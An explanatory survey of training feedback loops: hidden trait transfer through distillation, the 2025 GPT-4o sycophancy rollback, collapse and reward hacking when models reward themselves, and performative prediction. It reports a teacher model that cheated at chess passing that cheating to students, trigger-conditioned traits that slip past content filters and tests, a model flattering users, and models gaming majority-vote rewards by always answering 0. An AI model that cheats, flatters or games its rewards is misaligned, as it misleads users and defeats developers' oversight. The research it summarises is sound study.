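Dubiński and colleagues show that models can pass on more than simple preferences. They trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. In another test, a teacher that cheated at chess wrote lists of numbers. Students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token in these lists, which carry more information than the numbers alone. These students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the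 original model.

Most of this work covers a single teacher and student. Xie and Hu point out that researchers don't yet know whether such traits persist over several rounds of distillation.

### Why filtering by content can miss a trait

A content filter removes examples based on their content. It can work for goblins once somebody knows which words to look for, because the habit consists of using those words, but it cannot work for the nurse tags, because each tag is plausible and only their proportions are wrong.

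A teacher model's trait is even harder to detect in lists of numbers. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists written by a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary lists. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues had also asked language models to find the trait in the data, without success.

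Hadley and Gultepe then tested whether the numbers are linked to the preference by meaning. A cat-loving model might, for example, write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If the signal consisted of such associations, adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student should weaken it, but the noise made the shift in preference 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Meta's Llama. This suggests that much of the signal comes from accidental connections inside the network, which nobody could guess from the text.

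Some of the signal can lie in how often the teacher uses each number, a pattern that would not be visible in any single list. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that preserved only these frequencies. Students in the Pythia family still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original effect, and OLMo students acquired 5 to 36 percent.

Filtering the text is also not enough if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the students wrote text that did not mention animals, and the teacher supplied its next-token probabilities, which still included some for animal names. Leaving those names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer, although some remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

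Developers can test the student's behaviour instead, but they need to know what to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up a trait related to the teacher's rather than the exact one. A trait can also depend on a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on numbers the teacher generated. The student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and on none of the prompts with men's names or no names, so a test without women's names would have missed the trait.

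### When users' approval becomes the reward

People can also reinforce a model's habits by approving of them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

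This feedback comes from outside the model and is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something is wrong with the answer. But it is not an independent signal of quality, because flattery can raise approval without improving the answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the new reward.

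OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward, so it was likely to share the reward's bias. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

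OpenAI completed the launch on Friday, April 25. It monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since committed to testing for sycophancy before launches, and to blocking a launch over testers' doubts even when user trials look good.

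## What happens when a model rewards itself?

A developer who has neither user ratings nor correct answers can let the model supply its own training signal, for example by rewarding whichever answer it gives most often. This often works surprisingly well at first, but longer training on many problems has repeatedly produced models whose answers to the same problem almost always match and are mostly wrong. Researchers call this collapse too, although it happens within one training run instead of over generations of models.

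### Pseudo-labels and confident classifiers

The idea of training a model on its own answers is older than chatbots. Image collections often contain a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones, because labelling takes people's time. A developer can train a classifier on the labelled pictures, let it label the rest, and then train it on those labels as well. Labels that a model produces and then learns from as if they were correct are called pseudo-labels. If the classifier labels a wolf as a dog, the next round of training strengthens the mistake.

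Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that a model trained with simple pseudo-labelling overfits to its own wrong labels, which they call confirmation bias. They reduced it by blending pairs of training images and including a minimum number of images with true labels in every batch. With those changes, pseudo-labelling matched or beat more complicated methods on several standard image datasets.

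In test-time adaptation, a trained classifier keeps learning from the unlabelled pictures it receives in use, such as photographs taken in fog. According to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), the dominant method is to minimise the entropy of the classifier's predictions, which makes them more confident. A prediction of 60 percent cat and 40 percent dog has an entropy of 0.67, one of 90 and 10 percent has 0.33, and a completely certain prediction has zero. The entropy is zero whether the classifier is certain of "cat" or of "dog", so it can reach the minimum by answering "cat" with certainty for every picture.

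*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) reports that the method often ends in that last solution, with a model that predicts one class for all images. *ZeroSiam* (2025) reports that the risk is greater with weaker starting models, and *REALM* (2023) attributes it mainly to noisy images when a model adapts to one image at a time. The usual defence is to skip images on which the prediction looks unreliable. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) adds a check that restores the original parameters if the average entropy becomes suspiciously small.

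### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning for language models. The model answers each problem 64 times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely, and in the next round the program finds the most common answer again. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it suits mathematics better than essays.

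Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions from four tests without using the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on the MATH-500 problem set. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gained 15 points on MATH-500. However, the Qwen model slipped from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on graduate-level science questions. In some runs, single answers after training were more accurate than majority votes had been before it. The model could not have achieved that by copying the first votes, so the votes must have improved along with the model.

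Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained for longer and on more problems. On two of their three training sets, training with the majority reward matched the best results of training with true answers. On the third, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply. Training with true answers kept improving the model. As accuracy fell under the majority reward, agreement between the model's answers jumped, and the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

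Shafayat and colleagues point out that always giving one answer is an optimal strategy under the majority reward, because the model then always agrees with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it earned the full reward.

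### One problem and three votes

The mathematics is simple for a single problem with two possible answers, A and B. This derivation follows Ding (2026), *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. The model answers A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts z, which is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when the model favours A.

The model answers three times. In the simplest reinforcement-learning method, each rewarded A raises z in proportion to 1 − p, and each rewarded B lowers it in proportion to p. The table shows the average change in z over the three answers, and how much each case contributes when p = 0.6.

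| Answers drawn | Probability | Average push on z | Contribution at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three A | p³ | 1 − p | +0.086 |
| Two A, one B | 3p²(1 − p) | ⅔(1 − p) | +0.115 |
| One A, two B | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p | −0.115 |
| Three B | (1 − p)³ | −p | −0.038 |

The two middle rows always cancel, which leaves

F = p³(1 − p) − p(1 − p)³ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F is the drift, the average direction in which training moves z. It is +0.048 at p = 0.6 and −0.048 at p = 0.4. Repeated training therefore pushes an answer that the model gives 60 percent of the time towards 100 percent, and one that it gives 40 percent of the time towards zero, regardless of which answer is correct.

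This drift is an average, and individual votes can go the other way. At p = 0.6, answer A loses the vote 35 percent of the time, so a problem that starts near an even split can drift toward either answer by chance. With more than two possible answers and a large vote, an answer needs only to be the most common one to win. A correct answer that the model gives 30 percent of the time can therefore win if no single wrong answer is as common.

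He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that larger votes also drive the model to its initial majority answer, provided that this answer stays in the lead and every update makes it more common. They then trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of using votes. Training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was correct on 22 of the problems, while two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This kind of training sharpens the model's existing preferences, so its value depends on whether the model already favours the right answers.

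### Five rewards that rise and fall

He and colleagues also compared the majority reward with four rewards for confidence, using the same small Qwen model and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every setting. Careful tuning only postponed the decline, to around 1,000 updates at best.

The rewards failed in different ways. One was the probability of the whole text, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others used average entropy, which the model learned to lower by repeating predictable phrases. The model declined most slowly with the majority reward and with self-certainty, which measures how far each prediction is from giving all tokens equal probability.

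Whether training stayed stable depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 updates with 32 problems in each. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more the model consistently started reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing the intended task. In repeated runs, training collapsed every time with 512 problems and never with 32.

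He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. They then trained the model on 32 problems for which its initial majority vote was almost always wrong. After 100 updates, none of the votes was right, yet the model had improved on two other tests. So using a small set seems to protect the model's general ability, but not its accuracy on the training problems.

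He and colleagues also use the collapse to compare models. They define the Model Collapse Step as the update at which fewer than 1 percent of the rewards match those that the true answers would give. In a fast version of the test, seven models reached it after between 14 and 195 updates. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers, so a developer could use the test to choose a model for that training, with less than a fifth of the resources needed to train them all. The test trains models without true answers, but finding the collapse step requires them, because the rewards have to be compared with correct ones. He and colleagues nevertheless describe the measure as needing no true answers.

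An external check, such as running code against tests, stays equally reliable throughout training. He and colleagues tried a partial version on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. These rewards became less accurate around update 200 as the model exploited its checker, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-trained model's success rate went from above 60 percent to over 80 percent. He and colleagues group this method with external rewards, but the model was still checking itself, so the result is better evidence that easy checking helps than that independent checking does.

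### Why many problems end with one answer

The derivation for one problem explains why a wrong majority grows, but not why a model should give the same answer to every problem, or why more problems should make this likelier. Ding traces both to the parameters that the problems share. In Ding's model, each of N problems has its own version of z:

z_i = u_i + λv

The number u_i belongs to problem i alone, while v affects all the problems, and λ is the strength of its effect. In a language model, v might be a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. Training changes z_i at the average rate

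dz_i/dt = (η/N)·F(z_i) + η·λ²·⟨F⟩

where η is the step size and ⟨F⟩ is the average drift over all the problems. The first term makes each problem more certain of its own answer. It shrinks as N grows, because each problem supplies only one part in N of the training. The second term moves every problem the same way, and it doesn't shrink.

If half the problems favour A and half favour B, their drifts cancel and the second term is zero. But chance in sampling soon tilts them all slightly towards one answer, say A. While the model gives its preferred answers between 50 and 79 percent of the time, the tilt strengthens the drift of the problems that favour A and weakens that of the others, so the drifts no longer cancel and the tilt grows. Beyond 79 percent, the drift weakens as confidence rises, and a small tilt fades. The outcome depends on whether the problems settle on their own answers before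 the shared tilt moves them all to the same one. With more problems, each settles more slowly, so the tilt has longer to grow.

The number of problems at which the tilt starts to win is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²·ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the initial tilt, a is how far each z starts from zero, and F* is the largest value of the drift, about 0.096. With a = 0.5, the model gives its preferred answer 62 percent of the time and the drift is 0.058, so the logarithm in the denominator is 0.51. In Ding's simulations, the numerator is about 2.6. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives 2.6/(0.01 × 0.51), or about 510 problems, and the simulated threshold was 536. Ding chose λ, so the resemblance to the threshold in language models means little. The formula does predict that halving λ roughly quadruples the safe number of problems, and the simulations came close to that.

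The race also fits the design of the experiment by He and colleagues. With 600 updates of 32 problems each, the model trains on each problem 600 times if the set has 32 problems, but only about 38 times if it has 512.

Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its task was to decide whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. In one version, Ding took the network's score for the digits and subtracted its score for the same digits with the two halves swapped. This removed the shared direction, because anything that raised every score equally cancelled out. This version never collapsed. When Ding put a shared term back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough term it happened in virtually every run. An ordinary version collapsed more often when it had more problems to train on or started out less certain.

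These experiments support the mechanism better than the formula. Forecasts based on the network before training were right in 71 percent of cases, no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. In one setting where the tilt could not grow according to the theory, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. When Ding also rewarded variety in the answers across each batch, the network no longer gave one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

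### How wrong votes can still help

Shared parameters can also protect a model from the effects of wrong votes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that researchers should judge the majority reward by its effect on a whole batch. They found that less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own contribution to the update, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch.

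The effect of wrong votes depends on how their errors add up. Suppose a batch has 400 problems, and the correct update for each includes a component of length 0.2 in a common direction, so these components add up to 80. Suppose also that 100 votes are wrong and that each adds an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and add up to only about 10. If they all point the same way, they add up to 100 and outweigh the useful part.

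For five models, Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority votes with the update from true answers on the same responses. They used the cosine to measure how closely the two directions matched. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for every model. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made a correct answer more likely on 82 percent of them.

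They also deliberately corrupted correct rewards, either at random or by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the cosine similarity between each update and the uncorrupted one for a small Qwen model. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Rewards corrupted (%, approximate) | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
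| 10 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random corruption makes the average update shorter without turning it. The length rule, with the same number of errors, eventually reverses it.

When Wilson and colleagues trained a model on its own majority votes on other problems, it also corrected some of its wrong majority answers on a hard test. Of the 66 test problems where the majority was initially wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 updates, about three times as many as chance variation in the votes would produce. Training on true answers helped more, raising majority-vote accuracy on all of MATH-500 from 74.7 to 84.5 percent, compared with 77.2 percent after training on votes. The errors of successive updates were slightly aligned, so they built up a little faster than random noise would. The runs were short and used a single Qwen model, and Wilson and colleagues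 note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

The accounts of Ding and of Wilson and colleagues are compatible. Early in training, wrong votes differ from problem to problem and mostly cancel. Once a model habitually answers 0 to everything, its errors go in the same direction on every problem, so a larger batch cannot cancel them. Nobody has yet followed one language model from the first state to the second while measuring both.

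### Gains that hide losses

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a less favourable account of the gains on small sets. They followed individual problems while three models trained on test questions. Overall, the models became more reliable on 44.5 percent of the problems, all of which they could already solve. They learned to solve only 0.7 percent that they couldn't solve before, and got worse on 21.6 percent.

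The losses were concentrated in the weakest model. On MATH-500, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters got worse on 53.8 percent of problems, compared with 0.8 percent for the stronger Qwen3-4B. Even so, Lin and colleagues report that the Llama model's average score rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent after training, because the gains on problems it could already solve outweighed the losses.

On problems that ended with a wrong majority answer, the correct answer often won votes early and then disappeared. In MATH-500, the Llama model's correct answers won about 58 percent of the early votes on such problems, and almost none in the last third of training. This looks less hopeful than the corrections Wilson and colleagues found, but the two groups trained differently. Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same test questions, which gives a wrong majority time to become permanent.

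### Buying labels and doubting votes

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model on a small set of problems with known correct answers, so that a developer can see when accuracy peaks. Stopping there keeps the early gains but doesn't add to them.

A developer can also obtain some true answers during training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that wrong votes used as pseudo-labels cause much of the damage. Training became stable when they used the true answers to remove those votes. Their practical method, CARE, instead predicts which votes are wrong, using small classifiers trained on signals such as the spread of the answers, their length and the model's internal activity. It keeps the votes that look reliable, requests true answers for the doubtful problems where a wrong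 vote would mislead training most, and drops the rest.

The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3. The two middle methods both used the correct answers to 20 percent of the problems.

| Parameters | Before training (%) | Votes only (%) | Random 20% true, votes for the rest (%) | CARE (%) | All true answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
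| 4 billion | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Providing true answers for a random fifth of the problems barely helped, because wrong votes on the others still led to collapse. Training on the true answers alone worked better than mixing them with all the remaining votes. CARE closed 55 to 88 percent of the gap between training on votes and training on true answers. Choosing which votes to ignore therefore mattered at least as much as obtaining true answers.

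Other remedies do without known correct answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check answers before the vote, so that a common mistake does not necessarily win. Lin and colleagues track how often each problem's majority answer changes. While it is changing, they weaken the reward and give a little credit to common minority answers. If a disputed problem then settles firmly on one answer, they skip most of its updates. Across four tests, their method raised the average score from 42.3 to 45.5 percent for one Qwen model and from 57.6 to 59.7 percent for another. For the Llama model, it cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 percent.

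In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) take a second vote after temporarily training a copy of the model away from its favourite responses. They choose the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. An answer with 60 percent of the first vote and 10 percent of the second scores 0.17, so it loses to one with 30 percent of both, which scores 0.30. Across eight tests, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 50.2 percent with ordinary votes, 50.9 with this method and 53.5 with true answers. A small Llama model averaged 27.8 percent with ordinary votes, 31.4 with this method and 31.5 with true answers.

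*SpeCal* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to responses whose internal activity resembles that of the model's other attempts at the same problem. It reports average gains over the best earlier label-free methods of 2.7 points on mathematics and 1.1 points on other kinds of reasoning. All these methods still have to infer from the model itself when its votes are reliable, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field lacks a formal account of when they are. A mistake that the model makes consistently, with high confidence and by similar reasoning, could pass all these label-free tests except a check with the outside tool.

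## What happens when a model's predictions change what it predicts?

When people act on a model's predictions, the predictions can partly shape the outcomes that later serve as its labels. Clicks, exam results and loan repayments are then not a fully independent check on the model, even though they come from events in the world and not from the model's own votes, as in a self-rewarding model. Retraining on such outcomes often leads to a stable model, and under some conditions it recovers the part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence. It can also lead to a poor model that fits the data it helped create perfectly.

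### Forecasts that come true or undo themselves

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes the predicted outcome more likely, as when a bank predicts that a borrower will default and charges a high interest rate that causes the default. It is self-defeating if it makes the outcome less likely, as when a forecast of light traffic draws more drivers onto the road. People can also respond to a model by changing its inputs rather than the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model predicts pupils' success partly from the number of books at home.

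The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ cannot be negative at ŷ = 0 or positive at ŷ = 1, so if R is continuous, the difference must be zero for some ŷ from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true when published.

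Suppose the share of drivers who take a certain road is 0.9 − 0.6ŷ when the forecast share is ŷ. A forecast of 56.25 percent would then be correct. A forecaster who doesn't know the formula could publish the latest observed share each day. After a first forecast of 30 percent, the next four would be 72, 46.8, 61.9 and 52.8 percent. They are alternately too high and too low but get closer to 56.25 percent, because each error is −0.6 times the one before. If drivers reacted so strongly that this factor fell below −1, an accurate forecast would still exist, but the published forecasts would move away from it.

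### Retraining on data the model has shaped

Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020. They called D(θ), the data that the world produces in response to model θ, the distribution map. Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ brings about. A developer who retrains on the latest data then chooses

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_t))

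A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, so it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), which measures each candidate's risk on the data its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The first is that the distribution map has limited sensitivity, so two models a distance r apart produce data distributions that differ by at most εr. The Wasserstein distance measures this difference as the average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The second condition is that the loss is smooth in the data, so this difference changes the loss's gradient by at most βεr. The third is that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least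 γ, so its gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best fit. A change of βεr in the gradient can therefore move the best fit by at most (βε/γ)r.

Retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ = εβ/γ. Retraining leaves the stable model unchanged, so when ρ is below 1, any other model moves closer to it with each round. At ρ = 0.5, less than a thousandth of the starting distance remains after ten rounds. If any one of the three conditions fails, retraining may not converge. Neural networks generally violate strong convexity, so the theorem can guide expectations about them but does not guarantee convergence.

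### A stable model can be a bad one

Suppose a model issues a single forecast θ, and larger forecasts make the outcome more volatile. The outcome follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1 + θ², and the loss is the squared error. The average loss is the variance plus the squared distance from the mean:

1 + θ² + (μ − θ)²

When the developer retrains, the previous forecast has already set the variance in the data, so the new forecast can't change it. Retraining therefore minimises only the last term. The first retraining sets θ = μ and later ones leave it there, with an average loss of 1 + μ². A developer who accounted for the forecast's effect on volatility would choose θ = μ/2, for an average loss of 1 + μ²/2. With μ = 10, this choice reduces the average loss from 101 to 51.

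The convergence theorem applies to this example, since ρ is at most about 0.8. It guarantees that retraining will arrive at a stable model, but not that the model will be accurate. If a developer deployed the better forecast of 5, outcomes would average 10, and the developer would conclude that the forecast was too low and return to 10.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never give a reason to change them. A developer can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it once and checking whether it changes. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) examines conditions under which a developer can find the optimum anyway. If the loss after deployment is a convex function of the parameters, a developer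 can find it by deploying slightly different models and comparing their results. Without convexity, the search may stop at a model that is better than similar models but still poor.

The example also shows the difference between two ways of reducing error, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning (fitting the existing data better) and steering (changing the data so that it is easier to predict). Moving the forecast from 10 to 5 raises the loss on the existing data from 101 to 126. The data then changes in response to the new forecast, and the loss falls to 51. Calmer outcomes are probably welcome here, but a platform could also reduce its errors by steering its users towards more predictable habits.

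A performatively optimal model minimizes prediction error, even if its predictions lead to bad outcomes. The bank's self-fulfilling model, for instance, can be very accurate. A school's dropout model has the opposite problem, because its prediction turns out wrong when teachers keep a flagged pupil from dropping out.

### Retraining can find what the model does not influence

The 2020 theorem says little about strong feedback. Hardt studies that case by assuming that some part of the outcome, however small, doesn't depend on the model. This part is the stable signal. For a platform that predicts clicks on videos, it might be the quality of each video, q. If f is the deployed prediction, the simplest version of the model is

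average clicks = c·q + a·f

where c is the strength of the signal and a is the strength of the feedback. With squared error and plenty of data, the best prediction for each video is its average outcome, so retraining gives

f_{t+1} = c·q + a·f_t

Predictions stop changing when f = c·q/(1 − a). As in the simplest closed loops, each round multiplies the remaining error by a.

In Hardt's example, 90 percent of what determines clicks on a platform is ranking and 10 percent is quality. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the fixed point is 0.1q/(1 − 0.9) = q, so repeated retraining eventually produces a model that predicts quality alone. Ranking has the larger effect on clicks in every round, but it only carries over the previous model's predictions, while quality contributes the same amount each time. The same equation describes a language model trained on 10 percent fresh data.

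The table shows predictions for two videos with qualities of 8 and 4, with the better video's prediction first in each cell. The first model ranks the videos in the wrong order, predicting 2 for the better one and 6 for the worse.

| Rounds of retraining | a = 0.9 | a = 1.5 | a = 1.5, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| 5 | 4.5 and 5.2 | 26 and 51 | 1.7 and 2.0 |
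| 10 | 5.9 and 4.7 | 206 and 391 | 1.6 and 1.1 |
| 20 | 7.3 and 4.2 | 12,000 and 22,600 | 1.6 and 0.8 |
| In the long run | 8 and 4 | no limit | 1.6 and 0.8 |

At a = 0.9, the videos are ranked correctly from the seventh round onward. At a = 1.5, the predictions grow without limit, and the worse video stays ahead because its early advantage grows as fast as the predictions do.

Regularisation prevents this. The developer adds a penalty of δf² to the loss, which discourages large predictions. Minimising (f − m)² + δf², where m is the average outcome, gives f = m/(1 + δ), so the update becomes

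f_{t+1} = (c·q + a·f_t)/(1 + δ)

With a penalty strength of δ = 1, the feedback factor falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and retraining converges to c·q/(1 + δ − a), which equals 0.2q. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty weakens the feedback loop.

The final predictions, 1.6 and 0.8, are each a fifth of the true quality, so their ratio is correct. The method recovers the direction of the signal, meaning the qualities up to a common scale. This is enough to rank the videos but not to determine how good any of them is.

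Hardt also shows a shortcut. In the penalised loop, the prediction for the worse video goes from 6 to 4.7 and then to 3.725. The second change is 0.75 times the first, and multiplying 0.75 by 1 + δ gives the feedback strength, 1.5. The signal c·q is then 2 × (4.7 − 0.75 × 6) = 0.4, a tenth of the video's quality, as expected. Two rounds of retraining are therefore enough to calculate both the feedback strength and the signal, provided that neither changes in the meantime and the data contain little noise.

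If only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale the whole list of predictions to a fixed length after each round, which stops the feedback from outgrowing the signal. Let φ be the angle between the predictions and the signal. Each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most a/(a + c), which is below 1 however large a is, so strong feedback delays the recovery but doesn't prevent it. With c = 0.1, the bound on tan(φ/2) halves in 11 rounds when a = 1.5 and in just over 100 when a = 15.

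These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Feedback of equal strength.** Suppose retraining uses no penalty, c is 0.1, and a is 0.9 for videos with eye-catching thumbnails and 0.5 for the rest. An eye-catching video of quality 4 settles at 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a plain one of quality 8 at 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the ranking is wrong. Hardt's analysis allows such differences and still proves convergence, but what retraining then finds is a distorted version of the signal.
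- **Some data on everything.** The platform may show some videos far more than others, but it has to go on showing every kind. A video that nobody sees produces no clicks to learn from.
- **A suitable response.** The best prediction must be a fixed signal plus a multiple of the deployed prediction. This covers some curved responses, such as click probabilities that level off near 0 and 1, if the developer uses a matching loss.
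- **A signal worth finding.** The mathematics identifies whatever attracts clicks independently of the model. That may be quality, but a misleading title could attract clicks in the same way, and retraining would recover its appeal just as faithfully.

The 2020 theorem can handle the simplest form of the 90 percent example, because 0.9 is below 1. Hardt's result also identifies what retraining converges to, allows large changes in which items people see, and provides two ways to handle feedback above 1.

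### When there is no stable model

Institutions often act only when a prediction crosses a cutoff, which makes the distribution map jump at that point. In a hypothetical example, 60 percent of a group of pupils graduate if their school gives them extra help, and 30 percent graduate if it doesn't. The school helps when a model forecasts a graduation rate of 50 percent or less. If the model forecasts 30 percent, the school helps and 60 percent graduate. After retraining on that result, the model forecasts 60 percent, so the school withdraws its help and 30 percent graduate. Retraining then returns the forecast to 30 percent, and the cycle repeats. No forecast is stable, because the graduation rate is 60 percent after any forecast of 50 percent or less and 30 percent after any higher forecast.

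In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this problem by letting the developer choose at random from a set of models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces. They prove that a large class of ordinary algorithms finds a stable mixture for any distribution map, including discontinuous ones.

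The proof relies on regret, which is the total loss of the models a developer deployed minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. A no-regret algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than T, the number of rounds. Farina and Perdomo show that an equal mixture of all T models falls short of stability by at most Regret/T, apart from sampling error that averages out. They need no assumption about how people respond, because a no-regret guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the model.

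For strongly convex losses, one such algorithm retrains the model on all past data instead of only the latest. If the school started with a single year in which 30 percent graduated, its forecasts would be 30, 45, 50, 52.5, 48, 50 and 51.4 percent, and would continue to approach 50. Pupils would get help in about two years out of three, so graduation would average 50 percent, and no other single forecast would fit the whole record better than 50 percent.

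This mixture is stable, but it isn't the best choice for anyone. A constant forecast of 50 would bring help every year, and 60 percent would graduate. It would also be more accurate, with a squared error of 100 every year instead of the mixture's average of about 200. The theorem rules out endless growth in the incentive to retrain, but it doesn't guarantee that a stable choice is a good one.

Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that when ρ is well above 1, finding a single stable model can be at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even if the distribution map has no jumps. But the known no-regret algorithms that make mixtures practical mostly need convex losses, so this guarantee does not directly apply to neural networks either.

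### How many models must a developer deploy?

A social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year, so a method that needs thousands of deployments would take decades. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer. It chooses each deployment so that the results rule out a large part of the remaining possibilities, much as someone guessing a number halves the range with each guess.

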